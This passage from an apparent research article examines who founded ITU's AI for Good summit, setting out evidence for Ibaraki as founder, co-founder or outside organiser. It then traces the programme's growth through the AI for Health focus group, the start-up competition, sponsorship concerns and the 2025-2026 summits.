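### Sole founder, co-founder or outside organiser

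The case for Ibaraki as sole founder rests on the order of events in O'Leary's account, in which Ibaraki was urging UN officials to take up AI before XPRIZE announced its prize. His profile on the CIPS site also quotes an introduction given at a private meeting of chief executives in January 2017, two months before ITU announced the Geneva summit. The speaker described him as "most recently organizing" the summit with ITU and XPRIZE.

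The speaker called Ibaraki an organiser, and probably relied on what Ibaraki had told him. The earlier steps depend mostly on O'Leary. Treating Ibaraki as the sole founder also gives Banifatemi and Scholl too little credit. The word "founder" in the biographies may not imply this, since a summit can have more than one founder.

Better evidence supports Ibaraki as one of several co-founders, and the best of it comes from the closing session. Marcus Shingles, the chief executive of XPRIZE, asked for applause for Scholl, Ibaraki and Banifatemi, the same three people as on the steering committee, and thanked "the three of you". Zhao then thanked the committees that helped organise the event, "in particular" Banifatemi and Ibaraki. Neither Shingles nor Zhao was a business partner of Ibaraki's, and each led one of the organisations that owned the event.

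Shingles called Scholl "instrumental" and Banifatemi "critical in pulling this together", but according to the transcript he named Ibaraki without describing his role. Zhao didn't name Scholl, perhaps because he thanked ITU's staff as a group. Shingles and Zhao were both thanking people for organising a summit, so their remarks don't establish who started it. If Scholl and Banifatemi count as co-founders because they steered the first summit, Ibaraki seems to qualify too. Werner and Sahota have a weaker claim by that standard, though Werner may have done more than the committee lists show.

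One can also see Ibaraki as an outside organiser who helped two institutions with their project. ITU had the building, the member states and the standing to recruit other UN agencies, and XPRIZE's staff produced the exhibits. Stuart Russell, who had no obvious stake in who gets the credit, thanked ITU in the closing session for "pulling off a near miracle" in bringing so many UN agencies and AI researchers together. He said he had tried to do something similar and failed. Ibaraki probably could not have done it without an institution like ITU either.

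This reading fits the official documents best, but they mainly show who owned and ran the summit. Ibaraki could have been both an outsider and a co-founder, depending largely on whether founding means having the idea or doing the early work. There is good evidence that he took part in the early work, but neither O'Leary nor the two organisations identify who first proposed a conference.

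## The year-round platform and Ibaraki's later involvement

ITU held the second summit at its Geneva headquarters on 15-17 May 2018. XPRIZE remained a partner, ACM joined as one, and the number of other UN agencies rose to 32. According to ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018), Secretary-General Houlin Zhao credited the first summit with starting a dialogue and expected the "action-oriented" second one to find practical uses for AI.

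The organisers changed the format to match, replacing the 90-minute discussions of 2017 with "breakthrough teams" that spent the whole second day on healthcare, smart cities, mapping poverty from satellite images, and trust in AI. Participants spent the third day judging whether the proposals were feasible, could grow, and addressed a truly global problem. ITU called this matchmaking between "problem owners" and "solution owners", and still describes the summit in similar terms.

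### A year-round programme

AI for Good became a year-round programme in March 2020, when ITU moved it online in response to the Covid-19 shutdowns. ITU writes that it launched hundreds of virtual sessions under the motto "All Year, Always Online". In 2022 it added a community website called the Neural Network. Members can use it to find one another, and it gives free access to the programme's content since 2017.

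Much of the programme's work is on technical standards. ITU sets up "focus groups" that do the preparatory work on a subject and pass their documents to its study groups, which develop the standards. Subjects have included digital agriculture, natural disasters, telecom networks and the environmental efficiency of AI. ITU's member states formally backed the programme in resolutions in Bucharest in 2022 and New Delhi in 2024.

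In 2020, ITU launched the Innovation Factory, a competition for start-ups. Young companies pitch in monthly sessions, and the finalists compete in a Grand Finale at the summit (AI for Good, *Innovation Factory*). The 2021 winner, DoctorOnCall, a Malaysian app for video consultations with doctors, received cloud computing credits, software licences and advice worth more than 40,000 dollars in total (AI for Good, *A win for health*). The same article describes the competition as growing, but its count of just over 150 entries from 39 countries is lower than the figure for the year before in Ibaraki's profile on the CIPS site, which is more than 200 entries from 60 countries. The 2025 winner was MamaMate, a product for maternal health in underserved regions (Acosta, 2025, *MamaMate wins again, this time at the AI for Good Innovation Factory*).

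The training work is newer. In July 2025, ITU aimed to train 10,000 people that year through its AI Skills Coalition (ITU, 2025). A year later, ITU's current Secretary-General, Bogdan-Martin (2026), wrote in *Together for AI for Good* that the coalition had 70 partners and more than 200 courses in 13 languages. She didn't mention whether it had met the target.

### AI for Health, from first meeting to final report

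The project with the most complete public record is the Focus Group on AI for Health, which ITU ran with WHO from 2018 to 2023. It aimed to standardize how to evaluate AI systems that help with diagnosis, triage or treatment. According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, an ITU study group set it up in July 2018, two months after the second summit. ITU counts it among the initiatives that came out of AI for Good. Thomas Wiegand, who at the 2017 summit had suggested machine learning as a subject for standards, chaired the group.

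About 106 people attended the first meeting and the workshop before it, at WHO headquarters in September 2018. ITU's *Report of FGAI4H Meeting A* (2018) records some confusion about how the group would work, which participants addressed by discussing a practical example, the identification of snakebites. They also discussed how to stop developers from cheating by tuning their systems to the test. A fair test needs data that developers haven't seen, so participants favoured having developers submit the model itself for evaluation. Because only doctors can legally make a diagnosis, participants also had to look for another term to describe apps that assess a user's symptoms.

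The group eventually had 24 topic groups, each on a medical field such as tuberculosis, dentistry or snakebite. Separate working groups dealt with general matters such as ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation. Wiegand's institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2021), reported that 127 people joined an online meeting in September 2021 where the ethics working group presented WHO's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. By March 2023, WHO had also worked with the group on guidelines on regulation and on evidence for AI-based medical devices, according to ITU's *Report of the 18th meeting (Meeting R) of the Focus Group* (2023).

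The group closed on 30 September 2023 after 19 meetings. Its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, reports 36 completed documents, which went to an ITU study group as material for technical standards. WHO also published some of them. The WHO guidance is probably the most useful result, because health ministries and regulators can use it without waiting for a technical standard.

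The evaluation system is less advanced. ITU describes the software platform as a proof of concept and the documents as a "solid starting point" for a benchmarking framework. The group did not finish all its planned documents. Some topic groups, such as the one on endoscopy, reached "mature" status, while ITU lists those on diabetes and falsified medicine as "archived".

The biggest gap in the group's work is that it did not address large language models, which became popular shortly before it closed. In her 2026 keynote, Bogdan-Martin gave the example of a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about swollen legs. If she asks in English, she would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, but if she asks in Kiswahili, she might be told not to worry. Many people now get medical advice from chatbots, a use the group's framework was not designed for.

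ITU, WHO and WIPO launched a successor at the July 2023 summit. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes it as a long-term structure that will issue guidance and help put AI to use in healthcare.

### The summits of 2025 and 2026

ITU reported more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries in July 2025, compared with about 500 people in 2017. The figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 count also covers the WSIS+20 High-Level Event, a 20-year review of WSIS held at the same Geneva convention centre that week. Even so, the summit had clearly grown a great deal. More than 50 UN bodies now support it, and Switzerland is a co-convener.

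Governments also played a larger part than in 2017. Ministers and senior officials had their own AI Governance Dialogue, with co-chairs from the United Arab Emirates and France. Other results included a database of AI standards and a joint initiative on food systems with three UN food and agriculture agencies.

The 2026 summit came immediately after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ended at the same venue on 7 July. According to Bogdan-Martin, leaders from more than 160 countries took part in the dialogue, and ITU helped coordinate it with UNESCO. A new UN scientific panel on AI presented its first evidence there. The panel's co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the first summit.

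Bogdan-Martin put the AI for Good community at more than 60,000 members. ITU's website still lists 37,000 "active contributors", but members need not be active, so growth may not explain the whole difference. Her main subject was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She pointed out that they have no passports or ID numbers, so hospitals and banks may not be able to identify them. ITU's standards director wrote in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) that ITU is setting up a focus group on the problem.

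The SDGs have become less prominent. ITU mentioned them in the opening paragraph of its 2018 announcement but not in its July 2025 press release. Bogdan-Martin did not name them in her keynote either, though she spoke of hunger, disease and a warming planet. ITU now writes that the summit connects innovators with problem owners "to advance the global challenges". This odd phrase looks like a revision of older text, because Frederic Werner's biography on the same page describes the summit as advancing the SDGs.

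The Sustainable Development Goals still appear in the title of ITU's *Identifying and scaling AI startups for SDGs*, and the projects on health, food and disasters fit particular goals closely. The work on agents, governance and skills is more about managing AI itself, as half of the tracks in 2017 were.

### Sponsors and commercial interests

Sponsors pay for part of the programme. In 2018 the gold sponsors were ACM, the Kay Family Foundation, Saudi Arabia and the consultancy PwC, according to ITU. On ITU's website, its partnerships manager now invites organisations that want to "be seen supporting" the platform to discuss sponsorship, and offers them in return a chance to network and showcase their talent.

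This is normal for a trade conference, but AI for Good also brings governments together to discuss AI policy and supports work on technical standards. Sponsors may have a commercial interest in both. ITU's 2018 announcement doesn't give amounts or describe any influence over the programme, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

The Innovation Factory is a clearer example. Amazon Web Services gave cloud credits to start-ups in the 2021 final, and one of its managers was a judge. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, judged the 2025 final (Digital Watch, *AI for Good Innovation Factory Grand Finale 2025*, 2025). Start-ups that build their products on free credits may well stay on as paying customers. The competition is therefore also good marketing for Amazon, though that doesn't mean the judges chose badly.

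The health group was more careful. At its first meeting, Wiegand asked contributors to avoid promotional language, and the group began work on its own rules for declaring conflicts of interest. In March 2023, when developers of a chest X-ray service proposed promoting it in other countries, he told them the group did not promote specific services, according to ITU.

ITU's site also includes some criticism of AI developers. One testimonial comes from Björn Ulvaeus of the pop group ABBA, president of CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies. He asked "Good for whom?" and argued that a technology is good when the people whose work made it possible consent to it and share in what it creates.

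### Ibaraki's posts after 2017

An ITU notice for the 2018 WSIS Forum confirms Ibaraki's place on that year's programme committee. It lists him as the keynote speaker for a 45-minute session on 19 March 2018, on trends in AI and how AI could support the SDGs. Reinhard Scholl was to introduce the session, and Werner was to co-moderate it and report on preparations for the summit. Ibaraki was evidently still working closely with ITU's organisers.

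His longest formal post was as a vice-chair of the AI for Health group. The study group appointed the first vice-chairs in July 2018, and Wiegand then proposed adding Ibaraki, as a representative of ACM, and Sameer Pujari of WHO in ITU's *FG-AI4H management team* (2018). The AI for Health group accepted both at its first meeting, which Ibaraki was unable to attend. ITU lists him among six vice-chairs in the final report, so he seems to have held the post for the group's full five years.

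There is much less evidence of what Ibaraki did in the group. The list in the final report gives only names and affiliations. At the first meeting, two other vice-chairs, Marcel Salathé and Ramesh Krishnamurthy, became editors of documents that the group adopted. Ibaraki was absent, which easily explains why he did not. He may have contributed later through ACM or by promoting the group, as he had done for the summit.

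Ibaraki is also on the "Brain Trust", a large advisory panel whose members help AI for Good find sessions and partners. The panel also includes Banifatemi, Werner, Neil Sahota, Bengio and Stuart Russell. The listing is weak evidence that he is still active, because ITU does not keep all the entries up to date. For example, it still lists Naomi Lee as an editor of The Lancet, although ITU had recorded her move to a British health institute by March 2023. Ibaraki's entry dates from November 2023.

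### Judging and writing

Ibaraki's most regular activity in the programme has been judging start-ups. He writes in his Brain Trust biography that he has been a judge since the Innovation Factory began. The CIPS profile lists him as a judge of the first final, in November 2020, and ITU's records list him as a judge of two later ones.

AI for Good's article on the 2021 final reports that Ibaraki questioned the start-ups about competition, regulation and other obstacles to growth. He also offered all five finalists "due diligence" services from REDDS, meaning the kind of examination investors make before putting money into a company. The article presents the offer as generous, and it may have been valuable, but it would also have given a venture capital firm a close look at possible investments. The article does not mention any investment by REDDS in the finalists. It calls Ibaraki "a long-time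 supporter and contributor", not a founder, and ITU's staff probably wrote that description themselves.

ITU names Ibaraki again on a judging panel with Seizo Onoe, its standards director, and Ulrike Tagscherer of the robotics company KUKA. The panel was apparently for the 2024 Grand Finale, since the entry comes just before an April 2024 event in a list ordered from newest to oldest. If so, this is the latest event where ITU's records clearly show him in a role.

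His articles are less useful as evidence because he held posts in the projects he wrote about. One article on his IT World Canada author page presents AI for Good and AI for Health as two of "three global initiatives" that are changing AI. Another, with "impacting billions" in its title, praises Microsoft's contribution to the May 2019 summit. Ibaraki had received many Microsoft awards by then, so he was hardly neutral about the company either.

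He later wrote mostly for Forbes, and about other subjects. The CIPS profile lists about two dozen of his Forbes articles from December 2020 to January 2023, many of them on prize-winning scientists, quantum computing or start-ups. None of the titles mentions the ITU summit, though some of the articles may discuss it. One title includes the words "AI for Good", but it refers to a Microsoft competition for students.

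There is little sign of Ibaraki in the programme after 2024. He is not among the three judges Digital Watch names for the 2025 final, though he could still have attended that summit or spoken in another session. Bogdan-Martin and Onoe don't mention him in their accounts of the 2026 summit, but they name few people.

Ibaraki's biographies still use the founder title. One on the website of the IEEE Systems Council, an engineering body, calls him "Founder UN ITU AI for Good" and lists several current roles at IEEE, but no current post at AI for Good. It appears to be from 2025 or later, because it lists 23 Microsoft awards, two more than his November 2023 biography.
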